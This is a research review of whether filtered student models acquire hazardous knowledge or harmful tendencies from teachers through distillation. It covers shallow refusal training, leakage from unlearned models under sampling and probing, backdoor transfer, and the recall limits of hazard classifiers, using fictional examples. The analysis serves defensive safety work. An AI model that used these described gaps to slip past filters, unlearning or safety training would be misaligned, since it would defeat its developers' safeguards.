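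Tang and Yang explain the poor transfer of facts by the student's negligible probability for the right answer. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the answers were digits, and their training curves show the student spreading its probability across digits it can't tell apart. Suppose it gives all ten digits 10% each, and the teacher gives the right one 99.9% and splits the rest evenly. The reverse-KL push on the right digit is then about 0.8, almost as large as the 0.9 from forward KL. Something else must have slowed these students down. Every run used the same random seed and learning rate for distillation, so different settings might narrow the gap. A word like "quenite", whose probability starts near zero, would also face the obstacle that the formula describes.

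These whole-answer scores again understate how many individual table entries the students learned. Gemma's 32.95% implies that it got about 76% of entries right, if errors are independent. The students were much worse at using the new facts in longer problems, getting only 0.54% right when all seven steps of a chain required new tables.

Almost no knowledge passed to the student when Tang and Yang used questions about real events of 2026. The teacher had trained on the questions and answered 84.55% of them correctly. The student then wrote its own answers to the same questions, and the teacher graded them using reverse KL. The student's accuracy went from 11.25% to 9.64%. Many of the correct answers were probably names or phrases the student was very unlikely to write, so this case is closer to the "quenite" case than the digits are. But Tang and Yang report no forward-KL run on these questions,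 so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the choice of divergence.

Other research suggests that on-policy distillation mostly adjusts what a student already has. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that some teachers improved their students even with training problems the teacher couldn't solve, so the students weren't simply learning correct answers. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the student's and teacher's features, which are recurring patterns in their hidden states. In three experiments, distillation added no features to the student and only slightly changed how strongly it used the ones it shared with its teacher. But a student may not need a new feature to learn a new fact. It could learn the Orrin House code by linking its existing features for the house and the digits.

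However, Tang and Yang cite work in which a student did learn facts on-policy, from a version of itself that had extra information.

### Preferences that pass despite two screens

Preferences transfer from teacher to student much more readily. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, teachers trained on about 8,000 synthetic documents that treated people's love of bears, or another animal, as ordinary background knowledge. Their students were then trained with the five-step process above, using reverse KL over the full vocabulary.

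The first screen checked candidate prompts against a list of 238 words and rejected 13.5% of the documents. The second checked each continuation for the target animal, words associated with it, other animals and general terms such as "wildlife". It removed about 25% of the continuations by students of biased teachers, but only about 4% of those by control students. A language model later checked samples of the remaining text for subtler references and flagged well under 1%, yet the students still acquired the preference.

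The share that the second screen removed grew only for students of biased teachers, so a developer could use such a rise as a warning that a student is picking up a withheld subject. The warning would come only after the student had learned something, and it would not appear if the student learned a fact without writing it.

The bear preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings with different base models, including between Pythia and OLMo models and between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, it transferred more strongly than it did from a teacher built on the student's own base model. All the pairs had compatible tokenizers, however, and the experimenters compared probabilities only for tokens that both models represented in the same way. A filtered student pretrained separately from its teacher would therefore have less protection in this kind of training than the number-sequence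 experiments suggest.

Much of the preference seems to have passed through the probabilities of animal names. The biased teacher put words related to its animal among its top ten tokens more than a hundred times as often as an untuned model did. With forward KL on the teacher's top ten tokens, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. When Pythia-160M taught the larger Pythia-410M, almost none of the transfer remained.

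"Quenite" could transfer the same way, and screening more text, or using less of it, wouldn't prevent that. In one test, a few hundred distinct passages, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 passages did.

The choice of divergence also mattered less than it did for facts. The experimenters tried forward and reverse KL, each on the student's own text and on human-written text. In all four combinations, every student preferred bears more than its control did.

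### Attitudes to harm

Broader tendencies can also pass from teacher to student. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept the risk of harming people when that helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid such harm. Students based on two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B, wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions unrelated to safety. One of the teachers then scored only the tokens the student had written.

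| Teacher that scored the answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-accepting version | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Harm-avoiding version | 35.8% | 42.5% |

The percentages show how often each student avoided the harmful choice in a separate set of workplace scenarios. Students of the two altered teachers differed by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite, both statistically significant. When similar students trained on text the teachers wrote, the gaps were 27.7 and 23.5 points, although that experiment used a different set of questions. On-policy grading seems to have passed on a weaker version of the same tendency, and a hazard classifier would have found little to flag in the questions or the answers.

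Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found that a teacher that appears safe can pass hidden harmful behaviour to a clean student.

The same process can also pass safe behaviour to a student. Shang and colleagues trained an ordinary model with SafeLM-1.7B, a teacher of the same size whose pretraining data had been rewritten to make it safer. They then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

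| Training | Compliance before mathematics | Compliance after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM teacher, student's own text | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| SafeLM teacher, teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% |

On-policy distillation clearly did better, but the comparison doesn't show that the student's own text was responsible, because the on-policy version also used reverse KL while the other used forward KL. Reverse KL heavily penalizes tokens to which the student gives high probability and the teacher gives low probability, so it may account for much of the advantage. When at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the distilled student did no better on safety than one with ordinary safety training.

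Shang and colleagues also distilled from a teacher that lacked hazardous biology knowledge into a student that had it. The teacher was one of O'Brien's filtered models, and the student was an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. After distillation, the student scored 31.32% on a test of that knowledge, and fine-tuning on mathematics raised the score only to 31.97%. When a standard unlearning method was used instead of distillation, fine-tuning raised the score from 28.07% to 36.25%. A teacher's lack of knowledge can apparently pass to a student, as the reverse-KL formula would suggest. But they didn't retrain the student on the withheld biology, so it may have kept some knowledge that the test didn't detect.

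### From dispositions to facts

The animal and harm-avoidance results show that screening the text gives little protection against a teacher's tendencies. Like the owl result, they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar facts, because the students already had each tendency to some degree. In related experiments, the Pythia models gave the target animals probabilities of 0.11% to 1.24% before any training. Even the lowest is about a thousand times the filtered student's probability for "quenite".

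How much leaks probably depends on how likely the student already was to produce the fact. A name that wasn't in the student's training data should be hard to pass on with reverse KL. Quantities and choices between familiar materials are easier, because a filtered student still gives reasonable probabilities to ordinary digits, units and material names, and the teacher's grades only have to favor the right ones. Long procedures should again leak less, here because the student must write each step before the teacher can grade the next one.

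Developers often train the student on some of the teacher's text before on-policy distillation, and this could undo the protection that reverse KL gives. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the "quenite" passages in that text, and the student learns from the rest to give the word a probability of 1.2%. The reverse-KL push on "quenite" would then be more than 3,000 times as strong as it was for the filtered student, so the few passages the classifier missed could lead to a much larger leak during on-policy training.

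## Probing what refusing teachers still know

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after they pretrain it, so a teacher that refuses may still have hazardous knowledge from its pretraining data. A hazard classifier would normally keep the teacher's refusals, since they contain nothing hazardous. The teacher's probabilities or hidden states could still pass the hazardous knowledge to a student, depending on how much refusal training changed them and what text the developer gives the teacher.

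### Refusals at the start of an answer

A model's probability of writing a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a request $x$ is a product with one factor for each token:

$$q(y\mid x)=q(y_1\mid x)\;q(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots q(y_n\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

Refusal training can make the answer very rare by lowering only the probability of its first word. Suppose a teacher began its answer about Orrin House with "The" nine times in ten before refusal training and one time in 10,000 after it. The full answer becomes 9,000 times less likely, even if the later probabilities, including those for the digits, stay the same.

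Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B differ from their base models much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. They had another model write harmful answers to 330 requests, then measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every position of those answers. When the text already contained the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

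The opening words of an answer have a large effect even without refusal training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing, people who begin by refusing rarely comply afterward, and the base models had learned this in pretraining.

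The gradient for ordinary training on text, $p(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=y]$, helps explain why later tokens change so little. A base model that predicts a helpful answer gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, so the gradient there is large. After "I cannot", the model already predicts most of the rest of the refusal, so the gradient is close to zero. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar concentration of gradients at early positions.

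Qi and colleagues point out that people also rarely write training examples in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning seldom provides such examples either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that developers often penalise departures from the base model, which favours changing only a few tokens.

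More recent training methods can change a model's probabilities further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures the log ratio of the unaligned model's probability to the aligned model's for each token of an unsafe answer. Over positions 20 to 100, it averaged 3.3 for a baseline method and 9.0 for a staged one. If these are natural logarithms, the aligned models typically gave those tokens about 1/27 and 1/8,100 of their former probability. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and the final answer.

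Lowering probabilities doesn't necessarily remove the information they carry. If "4" starts out more likely than "7" and training makes both 27 times less likely, "4" is still more likely by the same ratio, and a high distillation temperature would make that ratio easier to learn. Divergence also includes changes in style. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) finds that the tokens that are more likely under a base model than under its aligned version are mostly formatting and structural elements.

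*SAVeR²* also reports very little divergence on general prompts. Developers want this because it means safety training hasn't damaged ordinary performance. But it also suggests that a refusing teacher's probabilities on harmless text are close to what they were before it learned to refuse.

### Looking past the most likely answer

Researchers often test unlearned models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Greedy decoding would miss the teacher's 4.7% probability for "4" at Orrin House.

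Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead sampled many answers to each question and counted those that leaked. From that count they computed an upper bound on the true leakage rate. Even if none of 1,024 answers leaked, the bound would be 0.29% at 95% confidence.

They applied the method to a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but the upper bound on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The true leakage rates could be lower.

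Scholten and colleagues also sampled answers from three models to 100 harmful requests. On average, the sampled answers were more harmful than those from greedy decoding. This experiment is closer to the case of a refusing teacher, but they scored the answers for toxicity, so it doesn't show how much accurate knowledge the answers contained.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with repeated sampling. Their metric is the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of $n$ sampled answers leak, the estimate for one question is

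$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They drew 200 answers per question. If two of them leak, the estimate is 1% for a single sample but 54% for 64 samples.

The table gives their results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's questions about fictitious authors, at a temperature of 1. GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE-GradDiff is one they propose.

| Model | Leakage with 1 sample | Leakage with 128 samples |
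|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The model that never saw the facts still got 62.2% of the questions right at least once in 128 tries, so lucky guesses, or an automatic scorer that accepted loose answers, must explain much of the apparent leakage. NPO scored about 12 percentage points higher than that model, and GradDiff about 21. These gaps are better estimates of what the models retained than their raw scores.

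RULE-GradDiff has the opposite problem, scoring far below the never-trained model. An ignorant model would sometimes guess correctly, so the low score suggests that the method taught the model to avoid the right answers. The model's probabilities might then reveal a right answer by making it conspicuously unlikely.

When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, those making up the top 20% of the probability, leakage barely grew with more samples, even at a temperature of 1. Most of the additional leakage therefore came from less likely tokens, which rarely appear in sampled text but always appear in full logits. Top-k truncation would keep many of these tokens, because developers usually set k to at least ten.

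The results also varied on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. A model unlearned with the RMU method leaked more as sampling became more random. A model unlearned with another method, NPO, stayed at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, however many answers the researchers drew. When they added "I don't know" as an option, the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish. This looks like damage to the model's ability to answer, so a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

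### Reading hidden states

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read information from another model's hidden states. A linear probe uses only weighted sums. If it works, the hidden states contain at least the information it reads. But *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) stresses that a probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy the probe would reach if the information were absent.

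*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) describes attempts to make models forget skills by training them on random labels. Linear probes worked about as well afterwards as before. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), image classifiers never correctly identified a forgotten class, but linear probes could often still recognise it. However, general visual features might be enough to separate one class of images from the rest, so the relevant comparison is with a network retrained without that class.

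Linear probes can also miss information. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a new output layer to write free-form answers from the hidden states at each layer of several unlearned models. They used 80% of the supposedly forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. In one example, a Llama 2 model gave 2004 as the year of a party, while the new output layer at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

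The same pattern appeared with hazardous biology. After three unlearning methods were applied, the models' own answers scored close to zero for leaked content, but the new output layers still recovered a substantial amount. RMU leaked heavily in this test, although it had looked effective under linear probes in earlier work.

The size of these leaks is uncertain because the new output layer could have learned some patterns itself. For Llama-2-7B, this layer has about 131 million weights, and the researchers trained it on questions from the same collection as the test. They did not list a model that had never seen the facts among those they probed. Their earlier results on guessing show how much a comparison with such a model could matter.

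*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that is harder to attribute to the probe. The experimenters partly reversed the change that unlearning had made to a model's hidden states, without using the forgotten facts themselves. This restored more than half of the lost performance on English questions, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the model.

In all these experiments, developers had tried to make the models forget something. Refusal training normally aims only to change behaviour, so it probably leaves at least as much knowledge in place as unlearning does. But *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) shows that this isn't guaranteed. A model taught to refuse questions it couldn't answer and then to refuse harmful requests kept its general knowledge, but a model taught in the reverse order gave substantially fewer correct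 answers to ordinary questions.

### What a matching loss copies

In hidden-state distillation, the gradient of the FitNets matching loss with respect to the student's translated hidden state is

$$r(h_{\text{student}})-h_{\text{teacher}}$$

The teacher's output matrix doesn't appear in this formula, so training pushes the student to copy every part of the hidden state, including parts that don't affect the teacher's words.

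Suppose a toy teacher's last hidden state has two numbers, and the second adds the same amount to every logit. Softmax cancels any amount added to all the logits, so changing the second number from 0 to 5 doesn't change the teacher's probabilities. Logit distillation therefore doesn't train the student to copy this number, but a loss that matches hidden states does.

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a more general version. Take a direction in the last hidden state along which some sensitive information $S$ varies. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that a unit step in this direction changes any logit, after subtracting a shift common to all of them. Let $\mu$ be the part of the hidden state along this direction that depends on $S$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the random noise added to it. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of the context and $S$, then

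$$I(S;\text{sampled token}\mid\text{context})\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu),\qquad I(S;\text{hidden state})\ge\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu)}{\tau^2}\Big)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and $N(\mu)$ equals the variance of $\mu$ when $\mu$ is normally distributed. With a variance of 1, noise of 1/15 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the hidden state contains at least two bits of information about $S$, while a sampled token contains less than 0.0002 bits.

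The theorem shows that a model can hide information this way, but not that refusal training causes this. The first bound also applies to one sampled token. A full set of exact logits would usually still contain a trace of the direction, because it is nearly equivalent to the last hidden state. Earlier layers are more of a concern, since they can contain information that never reaches the logits.

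The evidence is mixed on whether hidden states teach students more than logits do. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* reports a gain of 2–3%, but *TransMem* (2026) found that matching the teacher's last layer in addition to its output probabilities made results slightly worse at every strength of the extra loss. That is unsurprising if the last layer contains little information that the logits don't.

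Intermediate layers helped more in *PULSE* (2025), which used body sensors instead of language. A student without a skin-conductance sensor learned from a teacher that had one. Matching only the final representation gave worse results than a baseline with no such teacher, while matching all the layers gave the best results on most measures. Like the filtered student, this student lacked a source of information that its teacher had. But its other sensors may have picked up related signals, whereas an isolated fact like the gate code has no such substitute.

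None of these experiments tested whether a student could learn knowledge that its teacher refused to give. Even if a student copied the relevant features, its output layer might not turn them into words. The student would then fail the test questions but might learn the withheld subject unusually quickly from later fine-tuning.

### What could reach a student

What a student learns depends on the distillation text as well as the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues distilled logits from teachers with a hidden rule to refuse prompts containing three common words. Students refused 57.5% of such prompts when the text consisted of answers to general questions, which often contained those words, but only 5.0% when it consisted of number sequences.

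These students could already refuse requests, though. The claim that a refusing teacher's knowledge reaches a filtered student is an inference, and its strength depends on the text.

If the developer runs the teacher over its own refusals, little hazardous knowledge should pass to the student. After "I cannot share", the likely next tokens continue the refusal. The main exception is the first token of the response, when the answer would be very short. If someone asks only for the first digit of the Orrin House code, the teacher's probabilities at that position may still favour "4" over the other digits. For a longer answer, they would reveal at most the first token.

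A screened corpus is riskier because its documents aren't requests, so they don't trigger refusals. After "The Orvane process uses", the teacher might still give "quenite" a probability of 0.2. If refusal training changes probabilities on ordinary documents as little as *SAVeR²* found on general prompts, a teacher with refusal training would leak almost as much on these documents as one without it.

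When the text is unscreened, the student can learn hazardous knowledge from the documents, whatever the teacher's probabilities are. A developer who had filtered the student's pretraining data would have little reason to use unscreened text, but a classifier would still miss some hazardous passages. The teacher could make those passages more harmful by correcting their errors. If one gave the wrong duration for a step, the teacher might favour the right one, and logit distillation would pass that on to the student.

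On-policy distillation has a similar problem. A filtered student that hasn't learned to refuse may try to answer a dangerous request and continue past the point where the teacher would have refused. The teacher's scores on those later tokens could reflect what the teacher learned in pretraining. Training would also push the student to start with a refusal, so such attempts should become rarer, but dropping hazardous prompts would be safer.

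Experiments with refusing teachers have mostly measured whether refusals pass to the student. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a refusing teacher's probabilities to teach a student to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student did not refuse excessively after on-policy distillation. A student can evidently learn from a refusing teacher without copying all of its behaviour, but this result doesn't show whether the student learns what the teacher knows but refuses to say.

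Distillation can also weaken a student's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students better at those tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. Such a student would therefore be less likely to refuse requests for any hazardous knowledge it had picked up.

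## Tests of hazard classifiers on training text

A text screen removes only the hazardous text it detects. Most evidence on how much it misses comes from filters that developers built for pretraining data, which is mostly written by people. The same filters can screen a teacher's text, but their error rates may be different on it.

### How a screen works

A typical screen, like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, runs a quick keyword check first and sends only the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which scores them against a threshold. A large language model can review the hardest cases, but it takes too much compute to run on every document.

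Suppose the list for the fictional Orvane process contains "Orvane" and "quenite", and the first stage sends any document with two listed words to the classifier. It would send a page on how Orvane dyers soak quenite. A document containing only the sentence "The Orvane process uses steam to fix the dye" has one listed word, so it would pass without being checked by the classifier.

Recall is the share of hazardous text that the screen removes. Precision is the share of removed text that is hazardous. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless text that the screen removes. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also removes more harmless text.

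Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. This score doesn't show how much hazardous text gets through, because an F1 of 0.96 is compatible with any recall from 92.3% to 100%.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of text that is hazardous. A screen with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has 99% precision if half the test documents are hazardous, but under 9% if only one in 1,000 is.

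### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from 15,231 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP test had labelled as related to biological threats. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to extract technical terms and then check that each was relevant on its own. The final list had 6,178 terms. For the second stage, they trained a small model called ModernBERT on 198,184 labelled documents. They used large language models to help make the training data for this classifier, but not in the main filtering run.

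The filter used a very low threshold, 0.0105, and removed a document if any part of it scored higher. In the final stage of pretraining, which used more scientific text, it removed 4.96% of documents. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%, and the keyword list alone removed 9.36%.

On held-out documents from the WMDP collection, the keyword list had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. With web pages labelled by Llama added, recall was 98.21% and precision was 44.02%. The list had already flagged every added page, so the test included no hazardous web pages that the list had missed. The list's recall on ordinary web text could be lower. The full pipeline can't have a higher recall than the keyword list, because the classifier only checks documents that the list flags.

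O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so they made two harder versions of the test. The first dropped every question that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

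| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
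| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Guessing would score 25% on either hazard test. The filtered models scored close to that when they rated answers separately, but 9 to 12 points above it on multiple choice. They may have worked out some answers from ordinary biology or found shortcuts that remained in the questions. With 868 multiple-choice questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the scores in the table are too imprecise to show which filter worked best.

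Lack of practice with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the lower scores. When the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 other examples in that format, both improved by about two points and the gap remained. Filtering had little effect on general ability, and even the version that used the most computation added less than 1% to the training total.

To test whether the models could easily regain the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps, making two passes that totaled 305 million tokens. The researchers report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times better than models protected only by methods applied after pretraining.

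They acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many for a determined attacker, who could cheaply continue training. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. An unfiltered teacher weakens this protection because it can cheaply generate hazardous training text.

### Other pretraining filters

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a filter that the AI company Anthropic tested for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training text. Filtering lowered a model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored so close to 25% that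 the result is weak evidence of how much a stronger model would learn from text the filter missed.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using medicine as the proxy domain. Token filtering worked much better, even though its classifier had an F1 of 0.89 and the document classifier 0.94. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering raised the loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Token filtering raised it to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

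Token filtering can remove a hazardous passage from an otherwise harmless document. Models can learn a surprising amount from such passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) raises the same concern about biology in documents not labelled as biology. It tests a method that concentrates knowledge of a subject in one part of the model so that the developer can remove it. At the same level of general performance, this method suppressed biology knowledge better than either a weak or a strict document filter.

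Filters also differ in what they detect. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves harm-specific detection to future work. A student pretrained on data filtered this way could still have learned about weapons.

### DETER

Filtering keeps a model from seeing most hazardous text. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model to predict such text badly. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%, adjusting the weights to make that text less likely.

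The table shows how much PubMed text models with about 1 billion parameters then needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

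DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model (113 million parameters) to 20 times in the largest. The trend is promising, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest. DETER also raised the loss on biology exam answers more than filtering alone did, by 0.59 rather than 0.44 compared with no filtering.

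The advantage was smaller on medical exam questions. After the longest attack, of roughly 16 million tokens, DETER's loss on the correct answers was about the same as token filtering's, though higher than document filtering's. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text used for pretraining, so DETER delays relearning but doesn't prevent it.

Classifier mistakes also have more consequences in DETER. If the classifier misses a medical document, the document stays in the ordinary training data and the model learns medicine from it. DETER may also train the model to predict a harmless document badly if the classifier flags it by mistake.

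### How much hazardous text remains

Suppose a teacher writes $N$ tokens, a share $b$ of them hazardous, and the screen has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. Then

$$\text{hazardous tokens left}=Nb(1-r),\qquad \text{harmless tokens removed}=N(1-b)f$$

If 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset is hazardous, it contains 100 million hazardous tokens. A screen with a 1% false-positive rate would remove about 1 billion harmless tokens along with the hazardous ones it catches. The hazardous text that remains can be compared with the length of the WMDP papers, which average about 6,200 tokens each.

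| Recall | Hazardous tokens left | Equivalent in papers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 million | 800 | 8.7% |
| 98% | 2 million | 320 | 8.9% |
| 99% | 1 million | 160 | 9.0% |

Raising recall from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the remaining hazardous text but hardly changes precision. A developer who checks only samples of removed text could easily miss the improvement.

These amounts look large compared with some of the relearning tests and small compared with others. Five million tokens is 50 times what Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model on PubMed text, and more than twice what DETER needed. But it is less than 2% of the 305 million tokens used in the attack on O'Brien's models. Much of this difference comes from what the tests measured, since predicting medical prose requires far less knowledge than answering specialist questions.

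Relearning tests also concentrate the relevant text at the end of training and often repeat it. In the distillation example, 5 million hazardous tokens would be about one in every 20,000 training tokens, and the student could forget some of what it learned from them between exposures. The missed text would also be unusual. It might contain only vague passing references, which would teach little, or it might cover one narrow subject that the keyword list omitted, in which case 160 papers' worth of text could teach the student a lot about that subject.

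O'Brien's pretraining is a closer comparison because any missed text was scattered through ordinary documents. If 0.1% of the 550 billion tokens were hazardous and the filter missed 2% of them, about 11 million would have remained. The filtered models still scored near chance when they rated answers separately. This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model reached only 36.34%, and a more capable student could learn more from the same remaining tokens.

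For logit distillation, these figures leave out anything the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on harmless text.

### Screening text written by a teacher

A teacher usually writes in response to prompts, so the developer can screen the prompts as well as the answers. If each screen missed 5% of hazardous material and their mistakes were independent, 250,000 of the original 100 million hazardous tokens would remain. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an innocently worded question can lead to an answer that also looks innocent. If the second screen caught only half of what the first missed, 2.5 million tokens would remain.

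The developer can also replace any text the screen removes. False positives then cost only extra computation, so the developer can afford a lower threshold and higher recall. But asking the teacher for another answer to the same prompt can increase leakage. Suppose the teacher gives a hazardous answer to some prompt 90% of the time, and the screen has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the developer draws one answer and discards it when flagged, there is a 4.5% chance that a hazardous answer enters the training data. If the developer keeps drawing until an answer passes, that chance rises to

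$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.99}\approx 31\%$$

Dropping a prompt after its first flagged answer avoids this problem.

There is some evidence on how well screens detect model-written text. O'Brien and colleagues had a smaller Llama model rewrite their papers as lectures, exams and articles. These rewrites made up 7,338 of the 10,809 hazardous documents in the larger test of the keyword list. The list missed about 190 documents, so even if all of those were rewrites, it caught at least 97% of the rewrites. Rewriting evidently left enough technical terms for the list to work. However, a teacher's three-sentence answer is less likely than a full lecture to contain two listed terms.

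Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers entirely on text written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version without refusal training produced the harmful examples by answering WMDP questions, and Claude produced the harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. A classifier that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

The ranking changed on real pretraining data. Compared with no filtering, the smaller classifier alone lowered the trained model's score on weapons questions, while adding the Sonnet classifier as a second stage slightly raised it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier tuned on web pages could likewise perform poorly on a teacher's text, so developers should measure its recall on answers from the teacher they plan to use.

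Anthropic also used synthetic text to test a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The reported overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about 27% of the few hundred prompts were harmless. If there were 400 prompts, a true false-positive rate of up to 2.7% would be compatible with seeing no false positives. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. It monitors conversations and doesn't screen training data, but these errors show that a classifier with no false positives on synthetic text can still produce them on real text.

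None of these tests shows what happens when a refusing teacher and its classifier come from the same base model. The teacher will have declined many requests that it recognised as dangerous, so the hazardous answers it still gives will often be ones whose danger it missed, and a classifier built from the same model may miss them too. The Claude test couldn't detect this problem because the model that wrote the harmful examples had no refusal training. A better test would have experts label answers that the refusing teacher gave, then compare a related classifier with an unrelated one on those answers.

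Recall could also be lower in other languages. O'Brien's web corpus was in English, and an English keyword list would miss many foreign terms. A multilingual teacher could express the same knowledge in a language the classifier handles poorly, so high recall in English is weak evidence of high recall on the rest of its text. Even perfect recall on individual answers would not catch hazardous knowledge spread across several harmless ones. Classifiers may also behave differently on reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer.

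## Studies of harmless samples that add up

A hazard classifier checks each answer separately, but a student trains on all of them, so answers that are harmless individually can add up to a hazard. The student may combine separate facts into one that no answer states, or it may become more skilled in a whole field, including its hazardous tasks.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

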